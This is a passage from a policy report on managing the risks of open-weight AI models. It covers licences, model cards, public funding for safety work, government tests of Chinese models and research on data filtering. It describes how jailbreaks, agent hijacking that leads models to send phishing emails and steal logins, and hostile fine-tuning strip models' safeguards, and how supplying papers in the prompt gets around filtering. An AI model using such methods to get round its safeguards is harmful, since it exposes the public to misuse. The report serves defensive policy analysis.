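Only 106 of the 500 models had a use policy, and only some of those had RAIL licences. The researchers did not count Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, because neither the documentation nor the licence mentions it. Most Qwen models use Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without conditions on use. A user could therefore violate Alibaba's policy and still comply with the licence.

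Even a restriction in the licence is hard to enforce. If copyright does not protect weights, the developer has to rely on contract law, and a contract normally requires the user's agreement. American courts have often refused to enforce terms that a website merely links to. A person who downloads a derivative may never have seen the original terms, especially if someone redistributed the model without them. The developer also usually cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. Partnership on AI points out that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and that someone would have to pay for enforcement.

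No developer appears to have won a court judgment over a forbidden use of an open-weight model. Meta called the alleged Chinese military use of its models unauthorised but could not take them back. Use restrictions probably matter most to companies with lawyers, which may avoid a model with unclear terms. Careful users may therefore switch from the models with the most safeguards to ones with fewer conditions, while malicious users ignore the terms.

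Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models and attaching a use policy. That would remove the contradiction in Qwen's terms, but the new licence would not meet the open-source definition. Revoking a licence is even more contentious, as California found with its transparency act.

### What developers write about their models

Documentation norms may meet less resistance because they don't limit anyone's freedom to use a model. The usual document is a model card, which describes how a developer built a model, how well it performs and what its limits are. Hugging Face displays the card on the model's main page and provides a template with a section on risks, but few developers fill in that section.

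In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) checked the documentation of 456,545 ready-to-use models, using data from June 2024. They removed placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some tools insert automatically. Only 15.9 per cent of the models had any documentation of evaluation, and 2.2 per cent had documentation of risks and limitations.

The researchers then analysed 7,092 models that disclosed their training data and met strict definitions of open source. Developers reported an evaluation for 23.2 per cent of these models and documented risks for 7.9 per cent. The odds of risk documentation were about two and a half times as high for models with a reported evaluation, after allowing for differences such as size and popularity. Larger teams also did better on documentation.

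Competition, by contrast, seemed to discourage risk documentation. Among 789 language models on a Hugging Face leaderboard that ranked them by average score on six tests, the odds of a model having risk documentation were 53 per cent lower for each standard deviation of extra accuracy. This may be because leaderboards reward only scores, but the study can't show cause. Only about 70 of the models had any risk documentation, so the estimate depends on few cases.

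Chae and colleagues report much better figures. Of the 500 models in their sample, 498 had a card and 376 had some safety-specific content. The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Chae and colleagues looked only at very popular models and searched the whole card for words related to safety, whereas Chakraborti and colleagues included hundreds of thousands of obscure models and checked whether the developer had completed particular sections. A keyword search also counts vague warnings that the model "may generate harmful content", from which a user can't learn what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail.

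Popularity within the top 500 made almost no difference to how much safety content a model card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using many more safety terms than Qwen. This suggests that users put little pressure on developers to document risks, and that a few companies could improve the cards of many of the most used models by changing their internal templates.

Model cards are weakest at documenting where a model's behaviour comes from. A developer may train a model on another model's answers without saying so, and people who build on it then cannot tell which model its refusals or biases came from. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that records these sources and describes what happened in realistic attempts to misuse the model. The card would still depend on honest reporting, and on people keeping it attached as they modify and share the model.

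### Inside an open deepfake project

*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) uses interviews to show how developers reason when their work can obviously do harm. The eleven interviewees, who included developers, moderators and users, were involved in an open project for making deepfake videos. The project's leaders publicly opposed making sexual images of people without their consent. They had also released the software under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use it for any purpose and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms.

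Participants often cited the licence as the reason they could do nothing about misuse. "There is no takesies-backsies," one said. Changing the licence would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But one of the leaders who felt bound by it had helped to choose it. The freedom to use software for any purpose, known among developers as "Freedom 0", had become such a strong norm that they hardly saw it as a choice.

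Many participants also believed that deepfake technology would spread whatever they did. They pointed to rival programs and said the genie was "out of the bottle". They were partly right, and the Brown group made a similar point by replicating GPT-2. But if every developer reasons this way, each can disclaim responsibility for a result they produce together. Other participants compared the software to paint or Photoshop and held only the user responsible.

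The leaders considered a filter to block pornography but rejected it because anyone could remove it from the code. They also feared that users would move to an unfiltered fork with no ethical rules or moderators. One participant disagreed, arguing that a filter would stop many people who only wanted a quick result and lacked the skill to remove it.

The leaders did limit the help they gave. They banned people who asked for advice on making pornography, even where the subject might have consented, because they did not want to investigate each case. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one leader said. This was compatible with Freedom 0, which lets anyone use the software but does not oblige volunteers to help them. Refusing support probably had some effect because the program was hard to use. It would matter much less with today's image tools, which need hardly any skill.

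The developers' resolve was also limited. One sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography, but he tried not to look, because the reports helped him fix bugs. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness makes developers accountable for faults in their code, which others can inspect, but not for harmful uses, which are usually hidden.

The researchers studied one project, which they chose because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, and relied largely on what participants said about themselves. Other deepfake projects may well have set fewer limits; one competitor's GitHub page linked directly to a pornographic website.

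### Strengthening a norm without provoking resistance

Platforms influenced the deepfake project more than its members' fatalism might suggest. Google had removed it from search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login. To get the login requirement lifted, a leader adopted a code of conduct and removed pornographic images from old discussions. GitHub thus used a reversible penalty to get the project to adopt rules its own moderators could enforce. The leaders already wanted a better reputation, which must have helped.

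They also thought the treatment was unfair, because the competitor that openly promoted pornography had apparently faced no such restriction. Inconsistent enforcement weakens a norm because developers learn that getting into trouble depends more on press attention than on conduct. Deleting the project might have backfired. Participants expected copies to spread, as they had with youtube-dl, and those copies would not have had the project's moderators.

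An institution has a better chance of changing release norms if it builds on something developers already value, such as security or reproducibility. An evaluation that others can repeat, for example, also helps people improve the model. A rule against certain uses is likely to meet more resistance because it conflicts with Freedom 0, the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. The institution must also be credible. A company that sells closed models will struggle to persuade open developers to publish less, even if its reasons are sound.

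A request for risk documentation has to be small enough for one person to meet, because individuals contributed about 88 per cent of the models in Chakraborti and colleagues' large sample. Hugging Face's research found that the risk section of a model card took the longest and was the hardest to complete. A host could ask for a few specific answers and supply a simple test. It could also require a completed risk section for entry to a leaderboard, which would give people who compete for attention a reason to write one. Developers may paste in standard warnings, so somebody would have to check at least the most popular entries.

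Governments can support such norms indirectly, such as by attending workshops or using a community's checklist for their own models. Crootof also suggests rewards, such as tax incentives or research grants that require a risk assessment. These rewards would suit the university group, which already documents its work and needs the money. They would not influence the hobbyist who removes a model's refusals, unless the people who download and praise such models came to expect something different.

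## Public funding and mandatory spending on safety research and audits

Many developers would write better documentation or run more tests if they had the money. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds open-source software, surveyed more than 500 maintainers. Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) reports that a third were unpaid but wanted pay, and another third earned some money from the work but not enough to live on. Almost three-quarters of the projects had three maintainers or fewer. Governments can fund safety work on such projects or require others to fund it.

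### Why open projects spend too little on safety

Safety work on open software is close to what economists call a public good. A project cannot keep anyone from benefiting from a published fix, and one company's use of the fix doesn't limit another's. Suppose an audit of the imaginary training library costs €50,000 and would save 10,000 companies €100 each (invented numbers). Together they would gain €1 million, twenty times the cost. But no company will pay €50,000 to save €100, and each can hope that another will pay.

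A company that sells access to a closed model can recover the cost of safety work from its customers. Open projects often have no customers, so a safer release brings in no money. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue that safety work needs sustained investment, which volunteers and underfunded organisations cannot reliably provide. They also point out that developers make many safety-relevant decisions while selecting data and training the model. Volunteers who start with the published weights arrive too late to influence these decisions.

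The public-goods argument fits training libraries better than models, because nearly everyone who uses a library wants it to be secure and will install a free fix. Someone who downloads a model stripped of its refusals doesn't want the safeguards, since any harm will fall on other people, so funding can't make them choose a safer model.

### Four ways to pay

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who does the work | Main weakness for open projects |
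|---|---|---|---|
| Spending quota | Each developer, from its own budget | The developer | A project with no budget owes nothing |
| Levy | Companies above some size | Researchers and projects that a fund selects | Somebody has to collect and distribute the money |
| Public grant | Taxpayers, sometimes with donors | Successful applicants | Developers who never apply get nothing |
| Public audit | Taxpayers | Government testers | Testers find faults but can't make anyone fix them |

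Levies have a long history. Tan and colleagues mention the "light dues" that ship owners paid for lighthouses, and suggest that the economics of AI could become similar. In April 2025, Britain replaced voluntary donations from gambling companies with a compulsory levy to fund research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm.

### The call for a third of research budgets

The best-known proposal for a quota is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors published in Science in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. In October 2023, a group of Chinese and Western scientists that included Bengio had asked leading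 developers to spend the same share, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit research in at least the same proportion.

Neither text is a draft law. The figure of a third is a statement of priority, since nobody has calculated how much safety research would be enough. Both appeals are aimed at large companies and public funders, so they would affect a volunteer project only through its sponsors or a grant.

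In July 2023 OpenAI made a voluntary commitment similar to a quota. It promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling AI more intelligent than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its share. Outsiders could not have checked, because OpenAI published neither its total computing power nor the amount the team received. Enforcing a legal quota would require at least those two numbers.

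### Who pays and what counts

A spending quota is easy to assign to a company with accounts, but the training library has no research budget of its own. A regulator could count the spending of the two companies behind the library, although they could then meet the quota with work on their own products and do nothing for the library.

The university group does have a budget, mostly from a grant for training the model. If training costs €2 million and a third of the total must go to safety, the group needs €3 million. Unless the funder pays the difference, the group has to train a smaller model. For a hobbyist with a €30 budget for renting a graphics card, a third would be €10, and collecting it would cost far more than that. The Chinese company's budget is large enough to matter, but a Western regulator would struggle to inspect its accounts.

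Defining safety work is a harder problem. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something dangerous by accident, and also makes it sell better. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly as a safety method, and it later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. If the law counts such work, developers can meet much of their spending quota by improving their products, but a short list of approved activities, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, will soon be out of date.

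Companies will also be tempted to relabel existing work as safety research. China once gave lower tax rates to firms whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales, which is close to a spending quota. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that relabelled expenses made up about 24 per cent of the research these firms reported. Relabelling could well be worse with AI safety, because it is less clearly defined than research in general.

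To keep companies from meeting a spending requirement by relabelling ordinary research as safety research, a regulator could count only spending above a company's past level, or hire outside reviewers to check a sample of projects. It could also require companies to publish the results so that other developers could use them. A publication rule would need exceptions, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon should not be public. A levy avoids most relabelling by companies, since they hand the money over, but grant applicants can relabel their own research just as easily.

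### A quota and a levy compared

The numbers in this example are invented. A company spends €300 million a year on AI research, including €40 million on safety. An open project that many developers rely on has three volunteers and no budget.

Under a one-third quota, the company must report €100 million of safety spending, €60 million more than it does now. It makes up the difference by relabeling €30 million of existing work as safety and moving another €30 million from other research to safety. The open project has no spending that the quota applies to, so it owes nothing.

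Under a 5 per cent levy, the company pays €15 million into a fund. Administration costs €1.5 million, and the remaining €13.5 million is enough to give 90 projects €150,000 each. The open project uses its share to pay one maintainer for a year and commission an audit.

| | One-third quota | 5 per cent levy |
|---|---|---|
| New safety work inside the company | €30 million | None |
| Money for outside projects | None | €13.5 million |
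| What the open project receives | Nothing | €150,000 |

The quota produces more than twice as much new safety work, but all of it happens inside the company. That is preferable if the main danger comes from the company's own models, but the levy is better for shared software that nobody owns. If the company cut its own safety spending by €10 million to recover part of the levy, total safety spending would rise by only €3.5 million. A government could forbid such cuts, but it would then have to define safety spending after all.

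### What Heartbleed paid for

The best precedent for a sudden increase in funding is OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts connections between browsers and websites. In April 2014 its developers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug that had been in released versions for two years. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Much of the web depended on OpenSSL, but only one person worked on it full time, and the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. Steve Marquess, who managed its finances, wrote that the mystery was why such a thing had not happened more often.

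Within three weeks the Linux Foundation had persuaded Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and other companies to pay for the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Each company promised $100,000 a year for three years, and together they pledged more than $3 million. The initiative paid two developers to work on OpenSSL full time and commissioned an outside audit of the code.

The funding seems to have worked. The computer scientist James Walden found in a 2020 study that by the end of 2016, monthly changes to OpenSSL had tripled, the code had become much less complex, and the developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The number of known vulnerabilities rose as the software improved because people were finally looking for them. Someone who judges a safety grant by the number of reported faults could therefore mistakenly conclude that it had failed.

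Heartbleed is a less encouraging precedent in other ways. The companies paid only after a disaster, and they started with the project that was in the news. In 2021 a severe flaw was found in Log4j, a small logging tool built into a huge number of programs. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a stranger had gained the trust of the overworked maintainer of xz, a compression tool, by helping for years, and had then planted a back door in it. The money given to OpenSSL had not helped either project. Website operators could install a fix for Heartbleed, but many people who download a model keep the version they have.

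### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

Germany set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, in 2022 to pay for such work before a disaster. According to the fund's *Our first year*, it invested €15.25 million in 40 projects in its first twelve months. After two years it had invested more than €23 million in 60 technologies, an average of about €380,000 each, as Shiah reports in *Celebrating two years of empowering public digital infrastructure*. Applicants had proposed nearly 500 pieces of work worth €114 million, about five times what the fund had invested.

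The fund commissions work such as maintenance and security fixes. It also offers projects code audits and pays people who find or fix bugs. Log4j received money only after its own security disaster. Few of the funded projects are AI software, but some support it. *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development* (Nestor, 2026) lists among the recipients the foundation behind Python, the language most AI code is written in.

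Maintainers spend much of their time on work that is hard to describe in a funding application, such as answering questions and reviewing other people's code. So in 2024 the fund started a fellowship to pay up to five maintainers for a year.

Funded projects have had significantly more code changes than similar unfunded ones, but no significant increase in contributors or releases. This suggests that the money buys more work from existing contributors. The extra work is useful for a project with a single overworked maintainer, but it doesn't show that the software became safer, since code changes can add bugs as well as remove them. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) warns that funding may also alter the balance between paid and voluntary work. A volunteer may be less willing to fix bugs for free once a colleague is paid to do so.

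Other European funding has been smaller per project. The European Commission says its Next Generation Internet programme has put about €190 million into more than 1,700 projects since 2018, an average of roughly €110,000 each. In OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026), maintainers, companies and researchers asked the Commission for a European version of the German fund. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on the stewards of open-source projects but provides no money to carry them out.

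### The American programme and its conditions

In 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began a programme for the safety, security and privacy of open-source ecosystems. It offers established projects up to $1.5 million over two years. The programme covers flaws in code and weaknesses in how people work together, which would include the kind exploited in the scheme against xz's maintainer.

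The Python Software Foundation runs PyPI, the site from which most developers install Python packages, including PyTorch. It applied to the programme for $1.5 million to build tools that would check every new package for malware when it was uploaded, and the NSF recommended the project for funding. The terms required the foundation to affirm that it ran no diversity programmes that violated federal anti-discrimination law. The terms covered everything the foundation did, and the government could demand the money back after a breach. The foundation withdrew in October 2025, although the grant was large compared with its annual budget of about $5 million. A few months later Anthropic promised it $1.5 million, largely for security.

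Governments can use grants to influence open-source projects, but the conditions can drive away the people the grants are meant to help. The Python foundation feared having to repay money it had already spent, a risk a large company could have borne more easily. The security work still found a sponsor, but that sponsor was an AI company, and lesser-known projects may struggle to find one.

### The UK's alignment grants

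The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also runs the largest of these programmes devoted to AI safety. Its Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, which drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60. The budget is £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project* says grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

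Recipients include LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, which is building a system that proposes hypotheses and checks them in readable language. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. This work may help open developers if the researchers publish it, but none of the three projects focuses on open weights. The first recipients were announced only in February 2026, so it is too early for results.

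Researchers can't yet rely on the money continuing. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round in the summer of 2026, but according to the project's website, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely. Small projects may also struggle with how some grants are paid. Under another of its schemes, AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones. This is a sensible protection against relabelling, but a volunteer would have to cover the first month's costs.

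### What government testers found

Grants pay for work that developers want to do, while public audits can also cover developers who would rather not be examined, because testers can download the weights. Outside tests are useful even when a company has promised to test its own models. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework.

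The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When tested with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

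In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when testers asked in Chinese and 7 per cent when they asked in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the agreement.

Publicly funded tests can also correct a developer's claims. By DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) estimated the lag at about eight months. DeepSeek had chosen which results to report. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones that developers could not have trained for.

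In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of the public hijacking attacks succeeded. But it never refused when testers gave it a known flaw and told it to build a working attack. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did.

This comparison put the open model at a disadvantage. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American closed models with their developers' filters in place. A developer can't force such filters on people who download its weights. Part of the difference therefore comes from open release, and an American open-weight model would have the same disadvantage.

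Politics is another reason for caution. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary introduced the DeepSeek report by saying that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be accurate, and CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. But foreign governments will probably trust a joint test more than one CAISI runs alone.

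UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which the testers estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the steps. The network had no active defenders, so the results show a danger mainly to small and poorly protected organisations.

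### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI measures the gap between open and closed models by finding a closed model with about the same score as an open one and counting the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a gap of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a gap of nearly seven months. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

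The estimate covers only hacking, so it doesn't contradict CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came from tests in five fields, including mathematics and natural science. It is also a poor measure of how dangerous the open models are in absolute terms. If closed models improve quickly, open ones can become much more dangerous while the gap stays the same.

That is roughly what happened next. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had "broadly held", although Moonshot's new open model, K3.1 Pro, now matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June to which Anthropic restricts access. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is about equal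 given so few attempts. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and each successful attack cost about $42.

### What an audit can change after release

An audit published after release can still change what people do with a model. A bank that reads that the model's agents can be hijacked can choose another model or keep this one away from its e-mail. Hosts can add filters to the versions they run. CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support evaluations of AI systems during procurement. Just Security argues that published results would also make restrictions on particular models more credible and more likely to survive in court.

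When a closed model shows a new ability to attack networks, companies have perhaps four to seven months to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. They can use this time only if testers publish their results quickly. According to Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat in the Commerce Department for months. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing.

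The Kimi K3 assessment was much faster. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July, so Moonshot could still have withheld the weights if the results had been alarming, though it had no legal duty to do so. A developer that first offers a model on its own servers gives testers a chance to influence the release of the weights. An audit can affect only the next version if the weights are published on the day the model first appears.

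Criminals can also use published audits to learn which free model is best at hacking. The testers leave out the details of successful attacks, but the ranking alone is useful. Criminals could probably work out the ranking from public benchmarks, so the harm is likely to be small compared with the value of warning everyone else.

### Who gains from public money

A common objection is that public money for open software subsidises some of the world's richest companies. Brookings' *Five ways that Open Source Software shapes AI policy* points out that Google and Facebook already gain from outside research that uses their frameworks. If the state paid for PyTorch's security, Meta and Amazon could spend less on it. Tan and colleagues add that volunteers' tests, data and tools often benefit companies that sell closed models.

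The companies also help to shape the programmes. Microsoft's GitHub helped to fund the feasibility study for the European fund, as OpenForum Europe acknowledges in the study. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money for the Alignment Project, although AISI also tests OpenAI's models. Neither fact shows that anyone improperly influenced a decision, but critics can cite both.

The objection is stronger for libraries that companies would maintain anyway, because public money adds little to them. It adds a lot to a small, widely used component with little sponsorship, as OpenSSL was before 2014. Refusing to fund such a component because Google uses it would also leave hospitals and schools exposed. A levy would answer the objection more directly, since the large users would pay.

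Public money may also speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay American developers who deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars, hundreds of times the budget of the Alignment Project. Developers would get nothing for a safe model that performed poorly, so the scheme would pay for more capable models as well as safer ones. If users could then remove the safeguards, the government would have paid for a powerful model without them.

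Hedlin answers that people will use Chinese open models if there are no good American ones, so a safer American model would reduce the danger. This is persuasive as long as the subsidised model is no more capable than what anyone can already download, since a more capable one would give attackers new capabilities. The risk is much smaller when the government pays for audits, security fixes or research on safeguards, though even these can make a model more useful and therefore more widely used.

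## What safety work can achieve in a model that anyone can modify

How long safeguards last once a model's weights are public depends largely on when the developer does the safety work. Users can easily undo refusal training that was added to a finished model, but it is much harder for them to restore knowledge that the developer left out from the start.

### Why refusals and filters come off

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or behave more safely. It happens after the model has learned most of what it knows, and mainly changes when the model uses that knowledge. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), described the result as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. A little more training can make the model use them again.

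Researchers often measure a safeguard's durability by the number of training steps needed to undo it. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly after a batch of examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review 16 unsolved problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and report that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone the best safety fine-tuning within dozens of steps. They report the same for "unlearning", which tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model.

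Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which users with good intentions did so by fine-tuning models, and standard tests often missed the change. A hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork could make it less safe and never notice.

Companies that sell access to closed models usually add separate filters, which check each request and answer. Some developers of open models, including Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, have published filters too. A published filter helps a business keep its customers from misusing a chatbot, but a person who runs the model at home can leave the filter off.

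Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can realistically hope only for tamper resistance, which means making safeguards hard to undo.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* tests whether developers can make a model safer by never teaching it certain things. The researchers, from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got all the text, while others got a version without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

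The filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents that contained enough words from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then judge the flagged documents. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model. For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8.4 per cent of the training documents. This was cautious, but it also removed many harmless documents.

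The researchers tested the models on a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer without reading them. In a harder version that did not show the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was as good as the unfiltered model's.

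To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had withheld. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled those safeguards, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

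Filtering lasts longer because an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of uncovering what it already knows. But teaching it isn't very expensive. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Casper and colleagues think attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, but they don't know how hard it would be for an attacker to collect suitable text. The barrier could be serious for the imaginary hobbyist, who wants a model that never refuses but has no library of virology papers, though it would hardly stop a state laboratory.

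### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use information that appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each question with its abstract. A user with the right papers, or with a search tool connected to the model, can therefore get around much of the filtering without changing the weights.

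The researchers reply that anyone who can find the right paper could read it without the model. That is true of an expert, but a novice may need the model to explain the paper or combine it with others. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also be worse at finding and using information about it. Nobody had tested this directly in large models when they wrote.

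Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of chosen topics, helped with this weakness. Models trained this way failed the questions even when given text containing the answers. But no defence in the study, alone or combined with others, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to include errors and added the fake papers to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the papers taught them enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

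The largest open models have about 400 times as many parameters as the ones in this study, and it is unclear whether they need stricter filtering. Other experiments have had mixed results. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole technical fields but not for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt to filter data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Filters also have to work in many languages, and a developer may discover a mistake only after an expensive training run.

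### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because programmers use much the same skills to repair software as attackers use to break into it. Moonshot tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was rising as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

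Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

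These figures come from Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Without the cuts to the model's hacking skills, its score would have been 57.2 points higher than the previous model's. The cuts removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth of that gain. They also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks, which makes them look more effective, but a model that succeeds four times out of five is still very useful to an attacker.

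Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general skill. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security-testing company Irregular, found that the earlier K3 trailed the best closed models more in reliability over long operations than in basic security knowledge. Moonshot then gave K3.1 Pro much more training on many kinds of long tasks. A model that gets better at planning, programming and recovering from mistakes will also get better at hacking, even without security exercises. The test also supplies the source code and a hint, so the model can work out part of what it was never taught.

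Moonshot AI also made its cuts late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so the model had presumably learned about security from K3's original data before the cuts. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. The Kimi result is therefore good evidence that late cuts have a limited effect when general ability is rising fast, but a poor guide to what a developer could achieve by filtering hacking material from the start.

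Outside tests support this. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. K3 never used a flaw to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. By December, even with the cuts, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, although neither completed the hardest simulated network.

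According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard allows an open model to become more dangerous whenever closed models do. DeepSeek's model scored higher than Kimi, so the cuts to Kimi's hacking ability probably denied attackers very little. They would matter more if the other leading open developers made similar cuts. Moonshot may also have had its own government in mind, which a week earlier had proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware.

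Few developers publish a comparison of their model with and without a safeguard. Maier suggests that others could be asked to publish one. Public funders could sensibly make this a condition of a grant, because the comparison shows whether the money changed the model.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model harder to modify. One approach is to repeatedly simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights to make the attack less effective. Other methods, like circuit breaking, try to disrupt the model's handling of dangerous topics. These methods cost far less than training a new model from filtered data.

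Methods for making a model's safeguards resist modification have had disappointing results. Their inventors often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but when other researchers attack the same models, the best last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Models that resist longer tend to become less fluent and lose general knowledge. Training a model against a few known attacks may also leave it unprotected against a different one.

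These methods may still be worth combining with filtering. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them more resistant to some attacks, including prompts that contained worked examples. Casper and colleagues suggest starting such training earlier or running it for longer, but say it may be impossible to remove knowledge completely once a model has learned it. For now, it is reasonable to fund research on tamper-resistant training, but the training does little to justify releasing a dangerous model.

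### Testing a model in its modified form

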